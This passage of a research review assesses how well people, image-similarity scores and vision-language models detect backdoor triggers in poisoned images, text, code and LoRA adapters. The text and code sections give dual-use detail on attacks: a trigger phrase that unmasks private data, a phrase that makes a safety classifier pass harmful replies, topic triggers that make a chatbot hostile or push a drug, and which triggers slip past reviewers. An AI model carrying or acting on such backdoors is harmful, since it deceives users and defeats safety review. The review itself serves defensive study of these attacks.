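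People also mistake clean images for poisoned ones. In MNIST-M, a dataset of handwritten digits on patterned colour backgrounds, students wrongly flagged 30.3 per cent of clean images after seeing examples and 48.8 per cent without them. For ImageNet, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5.5 per cent in every version. A team reviewing sharp photographs can therefore expect far fewer false alarms than one reviewing thumbnails.

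There is much less evidence on physical objects. One of the backdoor attacks uses an accessory as its trigger, which Liu and colleagues represented with a picture of a mug pasted into the image and counted as a patch. The mug's outline or lighting may reveal that it was pasted in, but a hat that someone is really wearing has no such flaws. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues tested real objects in a scene, so their hit rates can't be assumed to apply to glasses, plaid shirts or potted plants.

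All these figures come from quick judgements. The median student spent 66 seconds on 20 single images, or just over three seconds each. Students also saw far more altered images than an auditor would. In the side-by-side version, 90 per cent of the pairs differed.

### What PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure

A test like this takes weeks, while a similarity score takes seconds to compute. PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the largest possible pixel value with the average error:

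$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

L is the largest possible pixel value, and MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, so a closer match scores higher.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) gives it as a product of three terms:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \left(\frac{k_1 + 2\,m_a m_b}{k_1 + m_a^2 + m_b^2}\right)^{p}\left(\frac{k_2 + 2\,s_a s_b}{k_2 + s_a^2 + s_b^2}\right)^{q}\left(\frac{k_3 + s_{ab}}{k_3 + s_a s_b}\right)^{r}$$

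Here a and b are the two images, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of an image's pixel values, and s with two subscripts is the covariance of the two images. The constants k keep the fractions stable when a denominator is close to zero, and the exponents p, q and r weight the terms. Identical images score 1. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) uses a neural network already trained to recognise objects. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) describes passing both images through the network and measuring the distance between the features it computes for each. Identical images score 0. Both *I2I Backdoor* and the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) present LPIPS as closer to human vision than the older scores.

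All three scores require the clean original, so they are useful to researchers who made the alteration themselves but not to someone who has only the suspicious image.

### Why the scores disagree about a small patch

Tajalli and colleagues computed ten such measures for every attack in their study. The table shows five of them for four triggers on Imagenette photographs, which the team scaled to 80 by 80 pixels. Total change is the sum of the differences over all pixels, and largest change is the biggest difference at any one point, on a scale from 0 to 1.

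| Trigger | Total change | Largest change | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 73 | 0.88 | 26.0 | 0.981 | 0.015 |
| Faint overlay | 1,620 | 0.20 | 20.0 | 0.697 | 0.203 |
| Warp | 225 | 0.19 | 33.3 | 0.981 | 0.014 |
| Fewer shades (BppAttack, 2022) | 151 | 0.02 | 40.6 | 0.983 | 0.002 |

The patch is the smallest of the four alterations by total change, by far the biggest by largest single change, and third by PSNR. Its total change is small because it alters so few pixels. PSNR squares each difference before averaging, so a few extreme pixels count for more. SSIM averages over windows, and although those that contain the patch match badly, the many untouched ones match perfectly and bring the average close to 1.

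One odd spot is enough for a person to notice a trigger, whereas similarity scores average over the whole image. The patch and the warp have the same SSIM and almost the same LPIPS, yet students in the test by Liu and colleagues flagged patches several times as often as warps. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different images and some of the patches in the student test were larger.

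Averaging also makes the scores depend on image size. DFBA, an attack that uses a fixed-size patch, had a PSNR of 25.3 on CIFAR-10 and 33.1 on Imagenette. The Imagenette images have about six times as many pixels, so the same patch produces about a sixth of the average error that it does on CIFAR-10, which alone accounts for the gain of about eight decibels. People do find small patches harder to see in large images, so the score at least changes in the right direction here.

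The scores are even worse at predicting detection for a colour filter. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, the filter had a PSNR of 12.6, an SSIM of 0.72 and an LPIPS of 0.083, compared with 19.0, 0.87 and 0.072 for the coloured square. The filter is therefore the larger change on all three scores, which measure distance from the original image. Yet students who never saw the original flagged the square 98.6 per cent of the time and the filter less than 40 per cent.

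The same problem probably affects DFST, an attack that applies a style filter. Its PSNR of 13.5 reflects one of the largest image changes measured by Tajalli and colleagues, but a moderator who hasn't seen the original might find the altered image less strange than that score suggests.

### Traces in the image and in the model

The same study measured the traces of ten attacks on four datasets in what Tajalli and colleagues call input, feature and parameter space. Input space is the image itself, which the image scores cover. Feature space is the list of numbers that a model computes for an image just before its final decision, and a backdoor leaves a trace there if triggered images form their own cluster. Parameter space is the model's weights, where a backdoor may show up as a few internal channels that respond unusually strongly to the trigger or have unusual influence on the output.

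The main comparison covers 76 backdoored models, which differ in attack, dataset and share of poisoned images. Tajalli and colleagues calculated a rank correlation for each pair of measures, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.66 between two image measures, −0.11 between an image measure and a feature measure, and −0.24 between an image measure and a parameter measure. No attack left the smallest trace in all three spaces (image, feature and parameter). BppAttack changed the images least but ranked in the more conspicuous half on both feature and parameter measures.

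A trigger's faintness in the image is probably a poor guide to how easily someone could find the backdoor in the model. The negative figures suggest that fainter triggers leave stronger traces inside the model, but the ranges for both figures included zero once the researchers accounted for similarities among models with the same attack.

Tajalli and colleagues did not test people, and they acknowledge that image measures reflect human perception imperfectly. Two of their findings still affect how to interpret any test of whether people notice triggers.

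Some triggers are more visible in use than in the training images. For an adaptive overlay attack on CIFAR-10, PSNR fell from 26.4 in the training images to 20.9 in use, and SSIM fell from 0.90 to 0.78. For the clean-label attack Narcissus, SSIM fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Attackers have reason to keep triggers faint in training images, because someone may inspect the images and because, in clean-label poisoning, they must still look like their class. In use, a stronger trigger makes the backdoor more likely to activate. When Liu and colleagues tested Saha's attack, students saw only the training images, not the more visible patch that the attacker uses later.

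Faint triggers also often fail to create a working backdoor. BppAttack's success rate was 73.6 per cent when Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 5 per cent of Imagenette, but 1.0 per cent when they poisoned 0.3 per cent. The trigger changes each poisoned image by the same amount in both cases, so people would miss it equally often, but at the lower rate the model has almost no backdoor. A human miss rate from that setting would therefore not show that a working attack can escape notice.

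Whether a trigger works also depends on the model. On CIFAR-10, with 5 per cent of the images poisoned, BppAttack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against ResNet18, a common image classifier, but 3.5 per cent of the time against a small vision transformer. For the warp, the figures were 98.5 and 22.1 per cent. Across five ResNet18 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the warp's success rate ranged from 63.6 to 99.8 per cent. A claim that people cannot see a working trigger therefore applies only to models on which someone has shown that the trigger works.

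Tajalli and colleagues found the same pattern of disagreement between the three spaces when they repeated the analysis with only the 61 models whose attack success rate was at least 60 per cent, so failed backdoors do not explain it.

### Do the scores predict what people notice?

Liu and colleagues computed 24 scores for each of the 23 kinds of alteration and checked whether the scores ranked the alterations in the same order as the students' detection rates did. Most papers skip this comparison. The table gives the rank correlations for the three common scores, with signs set so that 1 would mean people always flag the less similar images more often.

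| Score | Beside the original | After three clean examples | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The scores predicted detection well when students saw each image beside its original, which makes sense because the scores make the same comparison. When students didn't see the original, none of the 24 scores reached a correlation of 0.7, the researchers' threshold for a strong one. LPIPS had the highest correlation in both of these settings, which somewhat supports its reputation, but its lead was small. With only 23 alterations, a correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8.

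For noise spread over the whole image, the correlations stayed strong even when students had no reference at all, at 0.75 for both PSNR and LPIPS. This makes sense, because if alterations differ mainly in the amount of noise, a measure of that amount should rank them correctly. But nine of the 12 noise attacks were evasion attacks, so only three backdoors support the result.

Liu and colleagues report weak correlations between the scores and detection for patches and for other changes to the whole image, such as warps and filters. This is limited evidence against the scores, because there were only five patches and six of the other changes. Students also found nearly all the patches, which left little difference in detection to predict. The example of the filter and the square is stronger evidence, because the difference in detection was large and all three scores ranked the two in the wrong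 order.

These correlations use averages for whole attacks, so a score could rank attacks correctly and still fail to show which of two images from the same attack looks stranger. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, compares 15 scores, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, with people's ratings of how real individual images look. The images come from six evasion attacks and contain no backdoor triggers. Nearly all the scores correlated moderately with the ratings for one attack, but for two others there was essentially no relation, and some correlations were negative. No score matched the ratings reliably across all six attacks.

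An attacker can also exploit a score directly by adjusting an image until it scores well. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) points this out and therefore reports nine quality measures. Several measures are harder to game than one, but none of the nine uses human judges. For text, too, Wencong You (2025) found in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* that automated measures did not match human judgement.

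No similarity score has been shown to predict human hit rates for backdoor triggers in general. The comparison by Liu and colleagues comes closest to validating the scores, but it supports them only for side-by-side viewing and, on thin evidence, for noise. No newer study appears to have repeated it with backdoored images. A proper validation would measure hit and false-alarm rates for individual images, using people who do not have the original, and would include enough different patches, warps and filters to test each kind separately.

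## How often do people find triggers in text and code?

In text and code, as in images, the triggers people find are mostly those that don't fit their surroundings. In one test, 33 of 34 people picked out a trigger sentence in capital letters, but fewer than half found a reworded version of it. Triggers that consisted only of a topic blended in with ordinary questions. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three 2025 tests on chat prompts, film reviews and program code, with only 60 participants in total.

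### Trigger sentences and trigger topics

The largest of these tests is in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*. A LoRA adapter is a small set of add-on weights that fits a language model to a particular task, and people share thousands of them online. The researchers surveyed 311 adapters and found that an outsider could not fully reconstruct the training data for 276 of them. Their attack also alters the adapter's weights directly, so people who use the adapter have no poisoned samples to inspect and can notice the trigger only when it appears in an input.

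The researchers planted backdoors in four adapters. Two of them use a fixed sentence as the trigger. One adapter replaces names and addresses with placeholders, but leaves them readable if the text contains "SHOW ME ALL OF THE PRIVACY MASK ITEMS". Another classifies chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, and it labels harmful replies safe if they contain a certain polite introduction. The other two triggers are topics. A chatbot gives hostile answers when asked about Joe Biden, and a medical assistant recommends one company's drug to basketball players.

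For each backdoor, each of the 34 participants chose one of five texts, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The counts and 95 per cent intervals in the table are calculated from the reported rates.

| Trigger | Correct choices | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command in capitals | 33 of 34 | 97.1% | 85 to 100% |
| The same trigger, reworded | 15 of 34 | 44.1% | 27 to 62% |
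| Polite introduction, reworded | 8 of 34 | 23.5% | 11 to 41% |
| Each of the two topics | 6 of 34 at most | Below 20% | |

In the paper's example, a few lines about a legal dispute over a property, the command stands out because it is in capitals and seems to address a machine. The reworded version, "See official website for more details", could appear at the end of almost any notice. As a trigger, it worked nearly as well as the command. Still, 44 per cent (a d′ of about 0.85) is well above chance, since guessing would produce 15 or more correct answers in only about one in 800 such tests. People may have noticed the phrase because a pointer to a website is slightly odd in an account of a lawsuit.

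The result for the reworded introduction is compatible with guessing, which would produce eight or more correct answers in over a third of such tests. The results for the topics are also compatible with guessing unless fewer than three people chose correctly, so "below chance" alone doesn't show that topic triggers mislead people.

With one answer per person, 34 judgements are enough to show that people easily notice the command and that rewording it makes it much harder to notice. They are too few to show that a trigger is invisible, because 41 per cent of readers might find even the reworded introduction. The paper also describes only one set of five texts for each backdoor. If everyone saw the same set, each rate depends on a single triggered text and on how odd the other four texts were. The paper also doesn't report whether people judged the reworded sentences after seeing the originals,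 which could have taught them what to look for.

Participants saw only the inputs, but the outputs might have revealed the topic triggers. When the researchers replaced the trigger topic with another, the two backdoors still activated about a third of the time. Someone reading the medical assistant's replies might therefore notice the same drug coming up for patients with no connection to basketball.

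### A film review about Alberta

*SteganoBackdoor* ran a pilot on training data instead. Two of the six doctoral students found the one poisoned sentence among 99 clean ones from film reviews. The poisoned sentence was "The micromanagement from Alberta creates endless conflict." It is fluent and doesn't contain the trigger, the name James Bond, but it has no obvious connection to a film.

The two students may have noticed that, although the paper doesn't report their reasons. The other four had reason to let the sentence pass, since they knew that the collection contains odd sentences anyway. The students didn't see the sentence's label, which would have been another clue. The attack teaches the model to call any text about James Bond positive by giving the positive label to plainly negative sentences, such as this complaint.

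The researchers also chose a sentence that had already passed all their automated filters, which may have made it harder to spot than most. They rightly draw no conclusions from such a small pilot.

Fifty such sentences gave the attack a success rate of 93.5 per cent on the model used for the pilot. The automated filters removed 13 of them, and the remaining 37 still gave a success rate of 88.1 per cent.

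### Program code

Code differs from prose in that a programmer can write the same instruction in several ways without changing what the program does. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, use such choices of style as triggers. One example is a "while" loop where most programmers would write a "for" loop. They compared six style triggers with three older kinds:

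- dead code, meaning lines that never affect the result, such as an instruction to be carried out only if 1 is less than 0
- altered names, in which a variable's name gains a fixed fragment such as "_rb"
- adaptive names, which an algorithm chooses separately for each program to avoid detection.

Twenty people with a background in computer science took part in the study, split into two groups of ten. Beforehand, one group learned about backdoors in image models and the other learned about backdoors in language models. Each person reviewed 450 pieces of code, 50 for each trigger, and a group's verdict on a piece was "poisoned" if a majority of its members voted that way.

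Ye and colleagues write that 25 per cent of each set of 50 pieces was poisoned, but they also give the number as ten, which would be 20 per cent. All the hit rates they report fit 12 poisoned pieces, and several are impossible with ten. The false-alarm rates and d′ in the table are calculated from the reported precision, assuming 12 poisoned pieces.

| Trigger | Hits, image group | False alarms | d′ | Hits, language group | False alarms | d′ |
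|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 92% | 8% | 2.8 | 100% | 5% | Not finite |
| Adaptive names | 58% | 16% | 1.2 | 75% | 13% | 1.8 |
| Altered names | 50% | 21% | 0.8 | 67% | 16% | 1.4 |
| Style | 42% | 24% | 0.5 | 50% | 18% | 0.9 |

Both groups found nearly all the dead code, which a programmer can recognise as pointless without knowing anything about backdoors. They found about half of the style triggers, which is better than chance. On these figures, each group flagged 13 or 14 of every 50 pieces, and flagging that many at random would catch 26 to 28 per cent of the poisoned ones. The number of flags varied so little that it suggests the participants knew roughly how many poisoned pieces to expect, which a real reviewer wouldn't know.

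The adaptive names were easier to find than the simple ones, even though they are meant to avoid detection. Ye and colleagues explain that the algorithm sometimes picks names that don't suit the program. A programmer can notice such a name even when a detection program has trouble singling it out.

The study's claim that style triggers are the hardest for people to find is less well supported than its claim about dead code. Twenty people took part, but each decision combined ten votes, so each hit rate for an older trigger rests on 12 decisions. The results for style triggers and altered names differ by one poisoned piece in one group and two in the other. A majority vote also counts as a miss when four out of ten people notice something, whereas in an audit one alert reviewer might be enough.

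It's also unclear how well the tested style triggers worked. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the style attack succeeded 93 to 99.7 per cent of the time on four programming tasks. But in a preliminary test with 1 per cent poisoned, several individual style triggers succeeded about 2 per cent of the time or less on one task. The account of the human test leaves out which six triggers were used and how their results were combined. If the six included some of the weak triggers, missing those would matter little.

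### What gives a trigger away

In all three tests, people could notice triggers that did not fit the surrounding text or code. The capitalised command does not match the style of a legal notice, the sentence about Alberta is unrelated to film, and dead code does nothing, though readers assume that each line of a program has a purpose. Crude triggers made of rare words also make a sentence less fluent. A topic trigger or a common phrase fits its surroundings, so a reader who sees a single input has almost nothing to find.

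In the LoRA test, this pattern is partly a result of the design, because participants had to judge by naturalness alone. The code study is better evidence for the pattern because its participants had to identify poisoned examples and still found dead code far more often than style changes.

Breaks in topic or style are of limited use for spotting triggers because ordinary data has plenty of them too. Film reviews wander off the subject, and programmers choose bad names. In the code study, the groups also raised more false alarms when the trigger was harder to see, presumably because they flagged clean code with an unusual style.

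A style trigger works best when it is rare in the training collection, even if it looks normal in a single program. When Ye and colleagues tested style patterns that were already common in the clean code, the model had trouble learning them as triggers, and the average success rate fell below 50 per cent once a pattern appeared in 60 per cent of the clean examples. Few readers would notice that a pattern is rare across the collection, but a tool that counts style patterns might detect it. Ye and colleagues recommend building such counts for training collections.

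Another option is to rewrite the code, which doesn't require anyone to notice the trigger. Ye and colleagues asked ten language models, released in 2024 and early 2025, to put poisoned code into a standard style. This disrupted dead-code triggers in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, but style triggers in only 48 to 77 per cent.

### GPT-4 in place of a reader

Human tests are slow, so some researchers ask a language model how suspicious a text looks. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with GPT-4, a model from 2023, for an attack in which a language model also writes the triggers and the poisoned examples. In one task, the trigger is the phrase "fast food" and the backdoored model responds by recommending McDonald's.

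GPT-4 gives each set of examples a "Suspicious Score", apparently from 1 to 5, where, despite the name, a higher score means the text looks less suspicious. Older attacks that insert a conspicuous word scored about 2, subtler ones scored between 2.5 and 3.7, and Li and colleagues' own attack scored 5.00 at every poisoning rate in two tasks. The scores are the same for all three models they attacked, which suggests that GPT-4 rated the poisoned examples and not the models' answers.

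In the fast-food task, GPT-4 also acted as a detector. It caught nearly all the poisoned prompts with a conspicuous word, 40 to 70 per cent of the subtler ones and 5 to 8 per cent of those from the team's own attack. Li and colleagues call this a "critical blind spot" in detection, but a request for a fast-food recommendation is a normal prompt, so GPT-4 was arguably right not to flag it. They also report no false-alarm rate. If GPT-4 flags 5 to 8 per cent of clean prompts too, its d′ for this attack is zero, and if it flags none, it has a slight ability to detect the trigger.

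Before GPT-4 scored the examples, Li and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, to check whether each trigger sounded natural and to revise or discard those that didn't. The perfect score of 5.00 may therefore show mainly that two related models rate naturalness similarly.

Neither the results nor the description of the metrics compares the scores with human readers' judgements, so it's unknown whether people would rank the attacks in the same order. They would probably agree about the conspicuous words. It's also unknown whether a score of 3.5 means that most people would notice a trigger or that hardly any would. You's finding that automated measures of text did not match human judgement is a reason not to assume that the two rankings would agree.

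The LoRA study found such a mismatch between people and ONION, a simpler automated check that deletes words one at a time and uses a language model to measure whether the rest of the text becomes more fluent. The capitalised command was picked out by 33 of 34 people, but ONION caught 3.4 per cent of the inputs containing it. ONION flagged no clean inputs. The command is a grammatical sentence, so removing any one of its words doesn't make the text read better, but people could see that the whole sentence didn't belong.

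## How well do vision-language models find triggers when asked?

Chat models can find visible triggers, at least when the prompt lists the kinds to look for. Almost all the evidence comes from one 2025 test, in which a panel of five models caught all 37 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 8 of 263 clean ones. Some of the models did much worse on their own. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, flagged nearly half the clean pictures in one collection and missed every poisoned picture in another.

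### The TrueBiometric test

The test comes from TrueBiometric, a face-recognition defence by Wahida and colleagues in which five models vote. They took 100 pictures from each of three collections: PubFig, which contains photographs of 200 celebrities; LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), which has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people; and CIFAR-10, which contains thumbnails of animals and vehicles. The samples included ten poisoned pictures from PubFig, 17 from LFW and ten from CIFAR-10.

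The researchers submitted every picture to five chat models through the models' public websites. The models were xAI's Grok 3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1, all released in the first half of 2025.

The same prompt went with every picture. It asked for any unusual artefact that might serve as a backdoor trigger, and gave examples:

- out-of-place patches, stickers or patterns
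- unnatural make-up, such as lipstick, blush or eyeshadow
- hats or glasses that look digitally inserted
- grain, pixel noise or hidden watermarks
- any other change that looks deliberate.

The models had to describe the type, appearance and location of anything they found, or state that they had found nothing. The prompt calls each picture a facial image, apparently even when it was a CIFAR-10 thumbnail.

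Wahida and colleagues then read each answer themselves and recorded it as "poisoned" or "clean". If at least three models flagged a picture, the panel's verdict was "poisoned". The models saw only the pictures, without labels.

### How visible were the triggers?

The researchers used two attacks. One puts lipstick, eyeliner and blush on a face, and they describe this makeup as "imperceptible" in one part of the paper and a "visible pattern" in another. The other is the hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues, in which the poisoned training images should show no patch.

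Several details suggest that the chat models did see patches. Wahida and colleagues describe the altered CIFAR-10 pictures as "patched", and in their list of LFW pictures they name 12 of the 17 poisoned ones "Patch" and the other five "Trigger". When asked to restore the original pictures, the chat models mostly failed, but GPT-4.1 returned some CIFAR-10 pictures with the patch removed.

If the models did see patches, much of the test used the kind of trigger that people notice about nine times in ten. It is harder to judge how noticeable the make-up was, because the researchers did not show the pictures to people or compute a similarity score between the clean and poisoned versions. They measured how much they had to alter each poisoned picture before a classifier labelled it correctly again. The largest change to any pixel averaged 33 per cent of the full range for LFW, 22 per cent for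 PubFig and 9 per cent for CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that these differences reflect how strong and visible the triggers were, but the figures also depend on the classifier, which makes them a poor measure of what a viewer would notice.

They report no attack success rate either. The test therefore doesn't show whether the poisoned pictures would have planted a working backdoor.

### Hits and false alarms

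The table gives the number of poisoned pictures that each model caught and the number of clean pictures it wrongly flagged.

| Reviewer | PubFig hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | LFW hits (of 17) | False alarms (of 83) | CIFAR-10 hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 8 | 12 (13%) | 17 | 17 (20%) | 10 | 4 (4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 35 (39%) | 17 | 22 (27%) | 10 | 27 (30%) |
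| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 43 (48%) | 17 | 6 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini-high | 10 | 1 (1%) | 17 | 0 | 10 | 1 (1%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 10 | 2 (2%) |
| Majority vote | 10 | 5 (6%) | 17 | 1 (1%) | 10 | 2 (2%) |

The two OpenAI models were the most accurate. Each caught all 37 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged only 2 of the 263 clean ones.

Gemini also caught all the poisoned pictures, but flagged about a third of the clean ones, so some of its hits may have been luck. It flagged 39 per cent of clean PubFig pictures, so it would probably have flagged about four of the ten poisoned ones even without noticing the trigger. The prompt asked for the location of each artefact, so the researchers could have checked whether Gemini had found the trigger. They scored only whether the model flagged the picture, so a model that described a harmless shadow in a poisoned picture would still have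 scored a hit.

Claude's results varied the most. On LFW it caught every poisoned picture with few false alarms, but on PubFig it did little better than guessing. It flagged half of the 100 PubFig pictures, including seven of the ten poisoned ones, and flagging half at random would catch seven or more about one time in six. Claude's d′ on PubFig was about 0.6, compared with 1.9 for Grok. On CIFAR-10 Claude flagged nothing. Wahida and colleagues note the variation but don't explain it.

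The prompt may have caused some of the false alarms. Celebrities often wear make-up in photographs, and the prompt mentioned lipstick, blush and eyeshadow as possible signs of tampering. It also mentioned grainy textures, which may explain why Gemini flagged 30 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 thumbnails, since these are only 32 pixels across. A breakdown of what the models described in the clean pictures would help to test both explanations.

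### The printed precision figures

Wahida and colleagues treat clean pictures as the positive cases, so their performance table is easy to misread. Their "precision" is the share of clean pictures that a model left unflagged (1 − F), and their "recall" is the hit rate. The next table shows, in per cent, their printed precision beside the precision for poisoned pictures calculated from their counts.

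| Reviewer | PubFig, printed | PubFig, calculated | LFW, printed | LFW, calculated | CIFAR-10, printed | CIFAR-10, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 87 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 96 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 22 | 73 | 44 | 70 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52 | 14 | 93 | 74 | 100 | None flagged |
| o4-mini-high | 99 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 83 |
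| Majority vote | 94 | 67 | 99 | 94 | 98 | 83 |

On PubFig, the panel flagged 15 pictures, of which ten were poisoned, so its precision was 67 per cent, not the printed 94. Gemini flagged 45 to find the same ten, a precision of 22 per cent. The printed figures can be very misleading. On CIFAR-10, they give Claude a precision of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 90 per cent, although Claude missed every poisoned picture.

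If only 0.3 per cent of pictures were poisoned, a panel with the PubFig error rates would have a precision of about 5 per cent.

Wahida and colleagues argue that false alarms do little harm, because TrueBiometric adjusts flagged pictures instead of discarding them. Its second stage changes each picture until a classifier trained only on clean data labels it correctly. They report that this worked for every poisoned picture they tried and didn't change the classifier's answers on a random sample of clean ones.

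But the adjustment uses the picture's true label, which for a new face is the identity that the face recognition system must determine. The second stage also needs a classifier trained on clean data, whereas the researchers' threat model assumes that the defender has no verified clean dataset. It is therefore unclear whether the correction would help a legitimate user whose face the panel wrongly flagged.

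### Is the detection complete?

Wahida and colleagues claim that TrueBiometric detects poisoned images with 100 per cent accuracy. The panel did catch every poisoned image, but there were only 37. For 10 hits out of 10, the 95 per cent interval for the true hit rate extends down to 69 per cent, and for 17 out of 17 it extends down to 80 per cent. Pooling all 37 images would raise the lower end to about 90 per cent, but would treat spotting make-up on a celebrity and spotting an altered thumbnail as the same task.

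Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the picture-by-picture results suggest the answers weren't independent. Grok flagged all of the first seven clean LFW pictures on the list, one of the next 56, and nine of the last 20. If its 17 false alarms had fallen at random, the chance that they would include all of the first seven pictures would be about one in 200,000. Neighbouring pictures may show the same person, or the researchers may have submitted several pictures in one conversation, so that earlier answers influenced later ones. They don't say whether they started a new conversation for each picture.

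The prompt also gave the models a good deal of help by listing stickers, patches and make-up, which covers the triggers that the researchers probably used. Nguyen and Tran briefed their human reviewers in a similar way, and it is a reasonable way to test whether a model can see a known kind of trigger. It can't show how well the models would detect an unlisted kind, even though Wahida and colleagues assume a defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like. For example, neither the prompt nor the test included warped shapes or colour filters.

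The description of the test has two smaller gaps. The researchers don't say whether the person who read the answers knew which pictures were poisoned, which could matter if a reply was ambiguous. They also list the pictures under names such as "Original 1" and "Poison 1" but don't say whether the uploaded files had these names. If they did, a model might have been able to read the correct answer from the file name. Claude didn't flag any of the poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, which suggests that it, at least, didn't do this.

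### Shared errors and majority voting

A majority vote improves on its members if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that each of five models flags a certain picture with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of them flag it is

$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If each model flags 80 per cent of poisoned pictures and 20 per cent of clean ones, the panel flags 94 per cent of the poisoned pictures and only 6 per cent of the clean ones. Five mediocre models could therefore make a good panel. But if all five always gave the same answer, the panel would be no better than a single model.

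Wahida and colleagues mention the assumption of independent errors but don't test it. Their picture-by-picture tables allow a rough test. If each model had made false alarms independently and at its own rate, the panel would have wrongly flagged about 2.5 clean pictures from PubFig, 0.3 from LFW and 0.05 from CIFAR-10. It actually flagged five, one and two. If errors were independent, the total would reach eight less than 1 per cent of the time.

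Grok, Gemini and Claude caused all six of the panel's false alarms on faces, while both OpenAI models voted "clean" each time. Gemini and Claude flagged 26 of the same clean PubFig pictures, but would have shared only about 17 if their errors had been unrelated. On CIFAR-10, GPT-4.1 made only two false alarms, and Grok and Gemini also flagged both pictures. Some clean pictures presumably look odd, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the panel makes.

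The panel's perfect score also depended on a close vote. Grok and Claude both missed the same poisoned PubFig picture, so the panel caught it with only three votes, the minimum needed.

Either OpenAI model alone would have matched the panel's hit rate with a quarter of the false alarms. But the researchers could know this only after the test, and someone choosing a model beforehand might have picked Gemini or Claude. The five models averaged 34 hits and 34 false alarms, so the panel was a clear improvement on a model chosen at random. An auditor with a few hundred labelled pictures could do better by testing the candidates and using the best one.

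Vision-language models often make the same errors on other tasks. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models from eight families on ordinary questions about pictures. The correlation between two models' scores across questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, so using models from different developers helps only a little. On one set of questions, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. A vote weighted toward the more accurate models beat the best single model by 0.4 percentage points on that set and did slightly worse than the best model on another.

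Bugaud also tried giving each family a single vote. This recovered 26 per cent of the score on questions where the ordinary vote had overruled a correct best model, but lost 1.5 points on easy questions. The method can make results worse when it gives weak families as much influence as strong ones. It would probably have done so in the TrueBiometric panel, because the two most accurate members would have shared one vote.

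Stronger models might not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models were individually accurate or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5 per cent correctly. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Both studies used text questions, so they don't show how often current models would share errors about triggers.

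### Related tests

No one appears to have published a test that asks chat models from 2026 to flag poisoned or triggered pictures. The TrueBiometric figures are not a substitute, because newer models may see fine detail better and may be more or less likely to flag a clean picture.

The closest image test concerns adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns used in evasion attacks, not backdoor triggers. For *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) built a database of known patches and attacked pictures. Their system retrieves examples similar to each new picture and gives them to a vision-language model, which judges whether the picture contains an attack. Gemini 2.0 reached 98 per cent accuracy, and the best model with openly available weights, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, reached 95 per cent. However, pictures of similar attacks probably help a model more than a written list would.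 The result suggests that chat models can recognise patches, but it is weak evidence about fainter triggers. In *Silent Branding Attack*, GPT-4o failed to tell pictures with embedded logos from the originals, so chat models may also miss triggers that blend into a picture.

Researchers have also used vision-language models against backdoors without asking them to find a trigger. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes existing filters that use these models to check whether a picture matches its text. Other teams have tuned models to recognise triggered pictures.

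PRISM, a system by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, protects a finished classifier that may contain a backdoor. Each incoming picture goes both to the suspect classifier and to a separate vision-language model. A chat model in this role receives the prompt "Classify this image", and the system reads off how probable each class name is as its answer. It then measures how well the second model supports the suspect classifier's label:

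$$\Delta = \exp\left(S_{\hat{y}} - \max_{i \neq \hat{y}} S_i\right)$$

Here ŷ is the suspect classifier's label, and S is the second model's score for each class, which PRISM adjusts using pictures it has already accepted. If the classifier labels a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, the second model should score "stop sign" much higher, which makes Δ close to zero. PRISM uses the second model's label instead. The threshold for Δ adapts to each class as more pictures arrive.

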